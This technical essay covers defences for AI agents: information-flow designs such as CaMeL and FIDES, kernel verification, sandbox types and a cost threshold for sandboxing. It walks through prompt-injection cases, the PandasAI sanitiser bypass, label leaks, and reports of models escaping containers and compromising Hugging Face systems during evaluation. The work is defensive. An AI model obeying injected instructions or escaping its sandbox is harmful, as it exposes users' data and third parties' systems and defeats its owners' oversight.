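A web assistant or coding agent needs far more than arithmetic. Its owner may have to let it run programs and send messages, so the aim becomes to stop untrusted text from deciding which actions it takes. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a plan in a restricted version of Python.
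2. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. Where the plan has to extract something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and carries the labels over to anything it calculates from that value.
5. Before each tool call, a security policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

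Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. A message in the channel might contain a hidden instruction to delete files. The message can't add a deletion to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never received it. But it might cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, which is why step 5 is needed.

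*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first protection "control-flow integrity". Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan the interpreter takes, but can't add a branch.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents FIDES, a system that lets the model choose one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does. FIDES hides untrusted results in named variables, which the model can pass to tools without reading. If the model reads a variable, FIDES marks the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks calls that require trusted input. The model can also get a yes-or-no answer about the hidden text from a quarantined model. That answer carries only one bit, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it.

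CaMeLoT adds a check before the plan runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of possible states and uses a model checker, a program that explores such diagrams exhaustively, to test rules such as "never isolate a computer without approval". If a rule fails, the privileged model receives an example of the failure and tries to repair the plan. Like any sound checker that always gives a verdict, CaMeLoT rejects some safe plans. It assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, including numbers that could never occur.

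### The cost in completed tasks

These protections make agents less useful. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed before and after researchers added a protection, with no attack under way. AssetOpsBench tests teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks, and the other tasks come from AgentDojo.

| Protection added | Tasks | Model | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
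| CaMeL's separation, without policies | AssetOpsBench | Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| CaMeL's separation, without policies | AssetOpsBench | GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| CaMeL's separation, without policies | AssetOpsBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| CaMeL's policies | Banking | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% | Garby and colleagues |
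| FIDES with policies | Banking | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 52.5% | Costa and colleagues |
| FIDES with policies | Office work | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 59.0% | Costa and colleagues |

The percentages are rough estimates. The banking set has only 16 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval around CaMeL's 37.5% extends about 27 percentage points either way. Stronger models tended to lose less from the separation, but Fable 5 lost about four times as much as GPT-5.5.

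Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step after an unexpected result. Policies also blocked some tasks that a careful owner might want blocked, such as reading a file and making any payment requested in it.

Coding agents are probably among the worst affected, although none of these tests measured them. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right sequence of actions depends on what the tools return. That was true of 5% of the office tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. When an agent fixes a bug, what it should try next depends on each error message, so most of its work is probably data-dependent.

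The benefit of separation designs is harder to see in the newest models' attack rates. In Costa and colleagues' test, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent without policies, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. But when Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL. They warn that stronger attacks than those in the benchmark might still succeed. The argument for a separation design is that it should also stop attacks nobody has tried, which a benchmark cannot test.

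### Leaks in the separation

The protection covers only what the interpreter tracks. In Garby and colleagues' tests of CaMeL without policies, two attacks succeeded that the separation should have stopped. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. In effect, the plan executed the file as a program, so the attacker could call any tool without adding a branch.

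Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's labels could miss a secret. Their example can be written as a plan that should not reveal whether an account balance is above a threshold:

1. Set two public variables, "rich" and "temporary", to true.
2. If the secret balance is above the threshold, set "temporary" to false.
3. If "temporary" is true, set "rich" to false.
4. If "rich" is true, send an email.

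When the balance is high, step 2 marks "temporary" as secret, and the interpreter skips the assignment in step 3. "Rich" therefore keeps its public label, and the policy allows an email that reveals the balance. The interpreter updates a label only when it carries out an assignment, so it does not track the information that leaks through the skipped one.

A second leak was outside the interpreter. When a plan failed, an ordinary Python loop that did not track labels started another attempt. Whether a policy had blocked an attempt could reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts could reveal the rest.

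Connecting several protected agents can also break the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one CaMeL agent read a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. A hidden instruction in the database reached the coordinator as untrusted data. The coordinator included the instruction in its request to the third agent, which treated the request as coming from its user and emailed private data to the attacker. They fixed this by sending untrusted values through a separate channel that the third agent's privileged model cannot read.

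In response to the leaks, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, and proved a theorem about every program in it. Roughly, changing secret data cannot change the distribution of what an outsider observes, except by affecting whether the program finishes. A corresponding guarantee prevents untrusted data from affecting trusted results. Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, has verified the theorem for the same interpreter that calls the language model.

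The theorem holds for any model whose replies follow a fixed probability distribution given the conversation so far, even if that distribution is unknown. So the guarantee applies even to an opaque, random model, but it concerns the flow of information, not the quality of the model's decisions.

An agent written in LLMbda completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The agent completed that many tasks partly because its plans can explicitly allow the use of untrusted data. Both attacks exploited this permission. The user had told the agent to make whatever payment was listed in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. The proof remained valid because the plan had allowed this use of the file's data.

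### A verified kernel

If an attacker gets a program to run, the sandbox has to contain it, and that usually depends on the operating system's kernel. The seL4 microkernel, which provides only a few basic services such as protecting memory and passing messages, shows that it is possible to formally verify a kernel. In 2009, a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C do what an abstract specification requires. This rules out buffer overflows, a common way for attackers to take over a kernel. Later proofs cover the compiled kernel on some processors and show that one program cannot alter another's memory without permission.

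The original proof was about 200,000 lines long, and the team estimated that the work took roughly 20 person-years. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. At the same effort per line of verified code, 30 million lines would take about 70,000 person-years, although better tools should reduce this.

A coding agent needs Linux programs, which seL4 does not run directly, but an owner could run a whole Linux system in a virtual machine on top of it. Malicious code that took over Linux would still have to get past the verified boundary underneath. But the proof wouldn't cover any access to files or networks that the owner gave the virtual machine.

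The proof also assumes that the processor works as its model describes and that certain start-up and low-level code is correct. Devices that can write directly to memory need separate controls. For the version and configuration it covers, the proof makes a kernel bug a much less likely cause of a sandbox escape, but it doesn't quantify the probability of escape by other routes.

### Proving most inputs and sampling the rest

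When engineers cannot prove a program safe for every input, they can prove it safe for some inputs and test the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) presents DiSE, a tool that automates this. DiSE divides the inputs into regions according to the branches in the program. For each region, it can use a solver, a program that searches for proofs about logical formulas, to show that every input gives the same result. If the solver cannot, DiSE can split the region further or run the program on random inputs from it. At each step, it chooses the action that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most for the computation required.

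One example is a safety monitor that receives whole numbers, mostly small ones. It always reports "safe" for inputs below 50 and can fail only at 50 or above. One call to a solver proves that it cannot fail below 50, which covers 99.43% of expected inputs. The failure rate therefore cannot exceed 0.57%, even before anyone tests inputs of 50 or above. Each test in that range is about 176 times as informative as one drawn from all inputs.

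Sampling alone takes about three billion failure-free runs to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is at most one in a billion. If a proof covers everything except a region with probability w, the failure rate is w times the rate inside that region. The number of failure-free runs needed is then

n = 3w / 10⁻⁹

If w is one in 1,000, n falls to three million, and if w is one in a million, n falls to 3,000. If w is one in a billion or less, no testing is needed. Ray and Thakkar calculated these figures but did not test them in an experiment.

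In their experiments, DiSE needed about 520 runs to decide whether one program met a reliability threshold, while ordinary sampling had not decided the harder cases after 200,000. The advantage was smaller on a broader set of 126 short programs. DiSE calculated the exact rate for 59 of them, which sampling cannot do, but sampling gave the narrower interval on 62. Ray and Thakkar had started with 601 programs but left out 147 that took too long and 158 that used unsupported features, such as pointers and floating-point numbers, which would both be common in a real inference engine.

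DiSE cannot analyse a language model, but the same division could work for the software that receives its output. Suppose 99.9% of a product's replies contain no tool call, and an engineer proves that the software cannot pass any of these replies to a sink. Three million failure-free tests of replies with tool calls would then support an upper bound of one in a billion on the failure rate across all replies.

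That bound assumes ordinary traffic. An attacker would try to get a tool call in every reply, which would raise w to 1 and weaken the bound from the same tests to one in a million. Even that bound would apply to typical tool calls, not to the worst one an attacker could find. The proved region would remain safe because the proof covers every input in it, regardless of how often each occurs.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

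Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

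A formal guarantee can cover situations that no test has included, which matters when an attacker can adapt or a model can recognise that it is being tested. Sceptics doubt that anyone can write the formal model and safety specification that a proof needs for the most important harms. Whether a piece of text will persuade someone to do something dangerous, for example, depends on human psychology, which has no reliable formal model. Harm is also hard to define precisely, and a proof based on a poor definition may create false confidence.

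*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly anticipates this. It calls for a world model only as detailed as the specification needs, and suggests overestimating the possible effects where they are uncertain. A world model that assumes any reply is possible does this, and it was enough for the proof about LLMbda. For open-ended harms, though, a world model that allows for every possible effect may leave the verifier unable to approve anything useful.

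Arbitrary code execution is one of the more favourable cases for the programme's supporters, because the relevant events take place inside a computer and both the parser and the sandbox follow written rules. An engineer can precisely specify that no text reaches eval, or that a program cannot write outside one folder. The sceptics' argument is stronger for coding agents, because whether a deletion is permitted can depend on what the user meant.

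### What a proof leaves out

A specification can omit something its writer should have forbidden. If the calculator accepts powers, a user can enter 9^(9^9), which has about 370 million digits and could tie up the server. No function call occurs, so the proof at the start of this section still holds. Reviewers can catch some omissions by looking for harmful behaviour that the specification allows.

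The mathematical model can also differ from the hardware. Many network verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round them. According to Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample very close to the limit can therefore be valid or invalid depending on the software that runs the network. At temperature 0, a rounding difference could change which of two nearly tied tokens a language model picks. Programs can also cause memory chips to fail. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells, which it has no permission to change.

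Components that a proof doesn't cover can undo its guarantee, as the retry loop around CaMeL's interpreter and the third agent's inbox did. Before relying on a proof, an engineer can list all of its assumptions and test them directly, for example by running a hostile program in the finished sandbox.

The doubt that remains after a proof is a degree of belief about whether its assumptions hold, so it doesn't accumulate over calls as the risk from a per-call failure rate does. Suppose a proof rules out arbitrary code execution through the parser if certain assumptions hold, and an engineer is 99% sure that they all do. The engineer's probability of at least one such execution is then at most 1%, whether the product handles a thousand calls or a billion.

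## What a sandbox confines and how it can fail

A running program can do arithmetic and change the contents of its own memory without help. To open a file, start another program or contact a website, it has to send the operating system's kernel a request known as a system call. Sandboxes work by controlling these requests. A sandbox may refuse a request, answer it without involving the host's kernel, or pass it to the sandbox's own separate kernel.

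Code can attack only what it can reach. The *Security Model* in the documentation for Google's gVisor sandbox defines the attack surface as all possible interactions between a malicious program and the rest of the system. In each interaction, trusted software has to handle a hostile request correctly. An engineer comparing sandboxes therefore first asks which requests each sandbox accepts and which software receives them.

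### Five kinds of isolation

Language-level restriction limits the operations a program can use. An evaluator that accepts only arithmetic is an extreme example. WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that browsers and some servers can run, allows much more. A WebAssembly program gets a block of memory and can call only the functions that its host supplies, so it can't open files unless the host supplies a function for that. It can still reach the supplied functions and the runtime, which is the software that carries out its instructions. If the runtime has a flaw and shares a process with the harness, the program may gain access to the harness's passwords.

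WebAssembly programs start quickly and run at close to full speed, but each program and its libraries must first be compiled to WebAssembly, and some Python packages have not been. Restricting ordinary Python from within avoids that work but is much less secure, because Python offers many ways to do the same thing. AnyNode's list of forbidden functions failed for this reason.

Operating-system process rules restrict the system calls a program can make. The harness starts the program as a separate process, under an account with few permissions, and gives the kernel a list of calls to allow. The kernel refuses any other call or ends the process. Further rules can limit which folders the program may read or write. Coding agents often use these rules on developers' own computers because the program runs at nearly full speed and doesn't need a second operating system.

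The program can still reach the host's kernel through every call on the list. gVisor's developers point out that this same kernel enforces the rules, so a flaw in it can defeat the sandbox. They add that a filter is meaningful only if it allows just the calls a program needs, and that this is difficult when the program depends on a call as broad as ioctl, which covers many different operations on devices. The problem is worse for a code interpreter. Its owner doesn't know in advance which programs the model will write, so the list has to suit nearly all of them.

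A container combines several of these rules and gives the program a private view of the computer, with its own files, processes and network connections. ivision's *Most important container security setting*, a guide from a security company, names the Linux controls that make this possible:

- Namespaces determine what the program can see.
- Control groups limit how much memory and processor time it can use.
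- Capabilities split the administrator's powers into separate permissions, which the owner can withhold.
- Seccomp filters its system calls.
- Mandatory access control applies rules that the program's user cannot change.

According to VMware's *Containers and Virtual Machines*, many containers share one operating system, while each virtual machine runs its own full or partial operating system. Most Linux programs therefore run unchanged in a container and lose little speed. The drawback is that the host's kernel still handles their system calls. Docker, the best-known container software, blocks about 44 of Linux's more than 300 system calls by default.

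A user-space kernel puts another program between the code and the host's kernel. gVisor works like this:

1. The code makes a system call, for example to list the running processes.
2. gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel acts on it.
3. The Sentry, gVisor's replacement kernel, does the work using its own records of memory, files and processes.
4. If the Sentry needs something from the host, it makes a system call of its own.

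gVisor's documentation stresses that the Sentry never simply passes the code's calls through. *Gvisor inside* (2018), a set of technical notes, includes a log in which the host's kernel accepted only 55 system calls from the Sentry. Calls to open files and create network connections were not among them. The number may have changed since then. To take over the host, an attacker would usually need one flaw in the Sentry and another in something the Sentry can reach.

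This extra step takes time. When Ethan Young and colleagues measured gVisor in 2019, simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and opening and closing a file took up to 216 times as long. gVisor's developers have since reworked parts of it, so these figures are probably out of date, but the slowdown still depends on how much a program uses system calls. A calculation that spends one of its 100 seconds on system calls would take about 101 seconds if those calls took 2.2 times as long. Installing a package with thousands of small files could slow down far more. Some programs also fail because they need system calls or kernel features that gVisor does not provide, according to sysdesign-wiki, an online reference on system design.

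A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. The software that runs it, called the hypervisor, uses processor features to keep the virtual machine's memory separate from the host's. A microVM is a virtual machine without most of the simulated hardware. Firecracker, which Amazon released in 2018, provides little more than a disk, a network card and a console.

Code in a microVM can send any system call to the microVM's own kernel. Even if it takes over that kernel, it controls only the simulated computer, and it needs a flaw in a simulated device, the hypervisor or the processor to escape. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code in 2020, by its developers' count, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a general-purpose program that can simulate many more devices. Firecracker also relies on the part of the Linux kernel that manages virtual machines, so the host's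 kernel remains part of the boundary.

Firecracker's specification allows up to 125 milliseconds to start a small microVM and about 5 megabytes of extra memory for it. An agent that runs 50 commands in one microVM incurs the delay once, while starting a new microVM for each command would add about six seconds. The host must also expose its processor's virtualisation features, which some rented servers don't. Most Linux programs run unchanged, and Kata Containers runs existing container packages inside small virtual machines. Northflank, a hosting company, uses Kata Containers as its main form of isolation.

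*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest companies running models typically use microVMs or user-space kernels, while much open-source agent software relies on ordinary containers.

### Comparing the interfaces

| Isolation | What the confined code can reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Language-level restriction | The functions the host supplies, and the runtime | Someone has to convert programs and libraries |
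| Process rules | The host's kernel, through the listed calls | A short list breaks programs and a long one protects less |
| Container | The host's kernel, through most calls | Little loss of speed or compatibility |
| User-space kernel | The replacement kernel, which can make a few dozen host calls | Slower system calls, and some programs fail |
| MicroVM | Its own kernel, a few simulated devices and the hypervisor | Start-up time, memory and processor support |

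MITRE considers containers generally weaker than virtual machines because an operating system's kernel typically has a larger attack surface than a hypervisor. Lo Manto (2022) likewise calls the risk of escape "much higher" for containers. These rankings follow from how the systems work, and an engineer can't use them to calculate how often escapes happen.

Counting system calls doesn't give a rate either. Suppose, for illustration, that each call had an independent 0.1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. The chance of at least one flaw would be about 26% with 300 permitted calls and about 5% with 55. But some calls lead to a few lines of code and others to whole subsystems, such as the network software, so blocking five complicated calls might help more than blocking 50 simple ones. The Sentry is also a large program that may contain flaws. The counts are a good reason to expect fewer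 ways out of gVisor than out of an ordinary container, but they don't show how many fewer.

### What the owner lets through

Isolation technologies enforce rules that the owner has to choose, so a microVM with open internet access and a company's master password may be more dangerous than an ordinary container with neither.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on agents in August 2026. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it recommends blocking network access by default and allowing only the connections an agent needs, through an allowlist of approved destinations. If an allowlist doesn't give enough control, the owner can use a proxy that inspects each request, and have a person approve any that fall outside the agreed limits. For particularly risky work, the NCSC considers the most robust choice to be a disconnected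 environment, with tools and information downloaded beforehand. The information security manual of New Zealand's GCSB, a government intelligence and security agency, applies a similar principle to whole networks, where each part may connect only to the other parts it needs to function.

An allowlist often controls where a program connects but not what it does there. Suppose a coding agent is allowed to contact a code-hosting website to download libraries. If the website also accepts uploads, the agent may be able to send it the user's private files. A proxy that permits downloads and refuses uploads would block this if it can read the requests.

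Code can use any password or access key it finds in the sandbox. If a key permits changes to every project in a company, one hostile program could change them all without escaping. The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials with the shortest practical lifetime. A proxy can also keep the key outside the sandbox:

1. The program sends a request without a key.
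2. The proxy checks the destination and the requested action.
3. If it allows both, it adds the key and forwards the request.
4. It returns the reply without the key.

The program can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, but it can still make any request the proxy permits. If the key gives access to 1,000 customer records, the program may be able to read them all through the proxy, so the owner also has to limit which records the program can request.

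The owner also decides which folders to share with the sandbox. Sharing a user's entire home folder may expose saved passwords and private documents, while sharing a copy of one project exposes only that project. Making a folder read-only prevents changes but not disclosure. Someone should review changed files before copying them back, because a trusted program may later run one of them.

Limits on running time, memory and processes stop one program from using up the whole machine. Xebia's *Containers are not automatically secure* includes an example that limits a container to one processor, 256 megabytes of memory and 100 processes. A time limit also gives hostile code less time to find a way out, though it does little against a working attack that takes only seconds.

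If an agent starts behaving unexpectedly, the owner needs to stop it immediately. Turner reports that the NCSC thinks ending the agent's process may not be enough. The owner should also be able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model. The NCSC recommends recording the agent's actions and network traffic, and protecting the logs so that investigators can rely on them.

### Protecting the inference host separately

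The inference engine normally runs outside the tool sandbox, often on another computer, so the sandbox can't contain an exploit of a flaw such as the one in the vLLM parser.

An attacker who controls the inference host may be able to steal the model's weights, read other users' prompts or change the replies they receive. The host can also be harder to isolate than the tool environment, because the engine needs GPUs. Their drivers run partly in the host's kernel and accept complicated requests, which gives an attacker more ways to attack the kernel.

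The engine otherwise needs much less access than a coding agent does. It has to load a model, receive prompts, return text and write logs, so the owner can usually block nearly all outgoing connections without affecting the product. The owner can also run it under an account with few permissions, make the model file read-only and keep keys for other services on a different computer. These measures reduce what an attacker gains from a flaw in the parser, though they don't repair the flaw. The harness should treat the engine's replies as untrusted even when the engine runs on the company's own server.

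The NCSC's advice ranks network restrictions on four levels, and the strictest combines no external access with a locally hosted model. This removes the connection to an outside supplier but can place the inference host next to the tools. If code in the tool sandbox can contact the inference engine directly, a flaw in the engine may let that code escape. The owner can prevent this by making the harness the only component that communicates with both the sandbox and the engine. If a company rents a model, the supplier controls the inference host and the company can decide only which data to send.

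### Flaws in the boundary

A sandbox can fail because a flaw in the software enforcing its rules (the kernel, hypervisor, runtime or network filter) lets code perform a forbidden action.

Marchand and colleagues found that by April 2026 a frontier model had succeeded at least once on every task in the UK AI Security Institute's benchmark of container escapes. The researchers had inserted known weaknesses, so this result doesn't show how often models escape from patched and carefully configured systems. It does suggest that an owner shouldn't assume a known weakness is too difficult for an agent to exploit.

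The models also succeeded more often when they could use more compute. Marchand and colleagues warn that a model's failure within a small compute budget doesn't rule out a vulnerability. If an owner tests a sandbox for ten minutes and then lets an agent work in it all night, the sandbox will face a stronger attacker than it did in the test.

The probability that a particular patched system has an unknown flaw in its boundary is a degree of belief. If the flaw exists, all sandboxes that run the same software share it. If a provider runs 10,000 identical microVMs, an attack that works on one will probably work on the others, so their boundaries aren't independent.

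The owner can reduce this risk by installing updates promptly and exposing less software to the code. A second boundary of a different kind also helps, because the attacker then needs a flaw in each.

### Permitted connections that lead further

A sandbox can enforce all its rules correctly and still fail to protect its owner, because a permitted connection or file gives access to more than the owner realized. This counts as a sandbox escape. Many configuration mistakes cause this kind of failure. For example, if the owner accidentally gives a container permission to control the host, the kernel will allow the container to do so.

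According to OpenAI's technical report, models undergoing security evaluations in July 2026 bypassed their network controls through an internal software-package service they were allowed to use, reached the internet, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. If a sandbox's owner lets it connect to a service, containment therefore depends on that service's security as well as the sandbox's.

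The same problem can arise with an outside server. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that researchers had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a commercial product, that could let data leave through an approved server. The researchers had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. A filter that checks only the first destination can't control what that server does with the data.

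An engineer can look for indirect routes out of a sandbox by drawing an arrow for every permitted connection and following the arrows until no new destination appears. Suppose a sandbox can contact only a package server and a database. If the package server can contact the internet and the database can contact a backup system, the engineer has four destinations to examine instead of two. The code can't necessarily reach all four, since the package server, for example, may download only from a fixed list. For each arrow, the engineer has to find out whether a request from the sandbox can influence what the next service does.

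Removing network access doesn't close every route out of the sandbox, because the sandbox still has to return its results. Suppose a program reads a confidential file and prints its contents. The harness passes the text back to the model, and if the model also has an email tool, it may send the text to someone outside the company. The email tool runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's network ban doesn't apply to it. The owner has to consider the sandbox and all the model's other tools together.

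Isolating the code more strongly doesn't close any of these routes. If the owner moves the code from a container to a microVM but keeps the same allowlist, credentials and shared folders, the code can still use them. Closing a route requires removing a permission, narrowing it, or isolating the service at the other end.

The owner can often find these routes before an attacker does, because they depend on settings and connections the owner controls. Tests such as SandboxEval check what code inside the sandbox can do directly. Testers also have to examine the services that receive permitted requests to find out where those requests may lead.

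### Combining layers

Marchand and colleagues summarise NCSC guidance from 2022 and 2024 on separating programs that share a computer. The NCSC says an ordinary container generally doesn't provide a strong security boundary by itself. It recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove unnecessary network access and other privileges. The container limits what the code can do within the virtual machine, and the hypervisor protects the host if the code takes over the virtual machine's kernel, which the container shares.

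Suppose the container fails against one attack in ten, and the virtual machine fails against one in 100 of the attacks that get through the container. One attack in 1,000 then gets through both.

Now suppose 2% of attacks can also use a permitted connection that bypasses both layers. If this is independent of whether the layers fail, the total chance of failure is about 2.1%. A virtual machine 1,000 times stronger would lower it only to 2.0%, whereas removing the connection would lower it to 0.1%. The figures are invented, but they show why an owner should check the permitted connections before paying for stronger isolation.

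The NCSC's August 2026 advice covers both kinds of failure. Turner reports that the NCSC tells organisations to always run agents in sandboxes, use several layers of isolation, and check their configurations regularly. Its scale for isolating computing resources runs from no isolation, where an agent shares a machine with other work, to dedicated hardware. Dedicated hardware protects other programs from flaws in a shared kernel or hypervisor, but the agent can still misuse a password or an approved server. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that formal guidance will eventually replace this interim advice.

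*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This limits what an attacker can gain if every layer fails, though it doesn't make a sandbox less likely to fail.

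## Setting sandbox requirements without a precise probability

A system's owner has to choose a sandbox before anyone can say how likely an attack is to succeed. A common answer is to run all model-written code in a sandbox by default. The owner doesn't need a precise probability to justify this if nobody can put a useful upper bound on how often an attacker will get a dangerous output, the possible loss is large, and isolation costs less than the loss it prevents.

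### The argument for sandboxing by default

NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* bases this argument on a flaw that the company's AI red team found in PandasAI, a library that answers questions about tables. PandasAI sends the user's question to a language model, which writes Python code that PandasAI then runs inside the application. A sanitiser was meant to block dangerous operations, but the red team got past it by starting from an allowed library, moving to another that it had imported, and from there reaching a function that runs operating-system commands.

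In one demonstration, the team replaced the model with a stub that always returned the same hostile program. The program added an entry to the list of permitted items and then used that entry to reach the forbidden function. In another, the team claimed in a prompt that the work was already done and asked the model to return code they supplied, which would have created a harmless marker file.

An outside researcher reported a problem with the filter in April 2023, NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, and the maintainers released a fix the next month. In November 2024, they confirmed that the fix blocked the original demonstration, but five days later NVIDIA sent them a new demonstration that got around the fix. The maintainers also added a safety check by a language model and an optional extension that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA expects attackers to get past the check too, and calls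 sandboxing "the only reliable boundary".

The case is good evidence against relying on a filter for a general-purpose language such as Python. It is weaker evidence against checks in general, because an evaluator that accepts only numbers and arithmetic operators gives an attacker no library to exploit. NVIDIA also acknowledges that sandboxing has operational costs and says the benefits far outweigh them, but gives no figures for either.

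### Testing the premises

The first premise is hard to dispute for a product that reads outsiders' text, because passing tests is evidence only about inputs like the tested ones. However, a dangerous output does no harm without a sink, meaning software that would execute it. If an interface displays replies safely and no other software runs them, the owner can accept that an attacker may control every word and still not need a sandbox for tool code, because there would be no such code to confine.

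The size of the loss depends on what the code can reach, and an owner can list that much more easily than they can estimate an attack rate. A program in a disposable virtual machine with no network connection, passwords or private files can do little except waste computing time. The same program on a developer's laptop might find the keys to a company's servers. The list should include other people's systems, because an escape can damage those too, as Hugging Face found in July 2026.

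The third premise is the least certain, because isolation can cost far more than the software and servers. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new standards required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing used for the activity it covered. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the changes partly to early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. A company that runs a small code interpreter in a rented microVM would face much lower costs.

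Even a cheap sandbox can make a product less useful. For example, an agent without network access can't install a missing package or look up current documentation. If developers turn the restrictions off because they are too inconvenient, the owner still pays for the sandbox but loses its protection.

A sandbox can also give its owner false confidence. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software vendor Coder complains that people can't tell good sandboxes from bad ones. He describes a scheme from March 2026 that rates the strength of seven parts separately, from 0 to 4: isolation of the running code, resource limits, files, network, credentials, permitted actions and records. A network setting that a program can ignore scores 1, while a rule that the kernel enforces irreversibly scores 3. Separate scores are useful because an attacker can target the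 weakest part. A virtual machine with excellent isolation and a network rule that programs can ignore would have a respectable average but would not stop a hostile program from sending data out.

### The sandbox's own failure rate

A sceptic can object that if nobody can bound the rate of dangerous outputs, the same is true of the rate of sandbox escapes, so adding a sandbox only replaces one unknown probability with another.

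The usual reply is that a sandbox, unlike a language model, is fixed software that accepts only a limited set of system calls and connections. An engineer can therefore list them, read the code that handles them, and repeat the same hostile test after each update.

This makes a sandbox easier to examine and repair, but doesn't show that it rarely fails. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published by OpenAI in October 2026, includes "Escaping hardened virtual machines" among the findings of the company's red-teaming agents. OpenAI used its strongest models and a lot of computing power, so a typical attacker would probably do worse. The findings are still a reason not to treat a virtual machine's failure rate as negligible.

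People also disagree about what the July incident implies. Coder's chief executive thinks the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Both can be right, because an owner can't be certain in advance that a configuration has no mistakes. For training, OpenAI now combines sandboxes with virtual machines and a network perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet, and it monitors what the models do.

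In many cases, the owner needs only a rough failure rate for the sandbox, though the sceptic's objection is decisive when the owner needs an accurate one.

### A threshold for the decision

Let p be the probability that, without a sandbox, arbitrary code execution causes a loss L during a year. Let q be the fraction of those attacks that would still succeed with a sandbox, and c the sandbox's yearly cost. The expected yearly cost is pL without the sandbox and c + pqL with it. The sandbox therefore pays for itself if pL is greater than c + pqL, which rearranges to

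p > c / (L(1 − q))

Suppose a sandbox costs $50,000 a year, a successful attack would cost $5 million, and the sandbox would fail to stop one attack in ten. The threshold is 50,000 / (5,000,000 × 0.9), or about 1.1% a year. The sandbox is worth buying whether p is 5% or 50%, so the owner doesn't need to know which is right. The next table varies each input in turn. All figures are illustrative.

| Yearly cost (c) | Loss (L) | Attacks that still succeed (q) | Sandbox pays if p exceeds |
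|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $5 million | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| $50,000 | $5 million | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| $50,000 | $5 million | 0.9 | 10% |
| $5,000 | $5 million | 0.1 | 0.11% |
| $500,000 | $5 million | 0.1 | 11% |
| $50,000 | $500,000 | 0.1 | 11% |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | 0.1 | Never pays |

The threshold changes little with q unless the sandbox is very weak. It is only 2% for a sandbox that lets half of all attacks through, and reducing q from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers it only from 1.1% to 1.0%. An owner who doesn't know whether q is 1% or 50% can therefore often still decide. The threshold is much more sensitive to the cost and the loss, which the owner can estimate better.

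Testing is an expensive way to show that p is below the threshold. For a product that handles ten million calls a year, a threshold of 1.1% a year is about one event per 900 million calls. By the rule of three, the owner would need about 2.7 billion clean calls to show with 95% confidence that the rate was lower. At one cent a call, the test would cost $27 million, more than 500 times the yearly cost of the sandbox, and would cover only ordinary traffic. Evidence that p is above the threshold is much easier to find. If a red team finds a reliable attack and outsiders have a reason to try it, few owners could argue that the yearly risk is under 1%.

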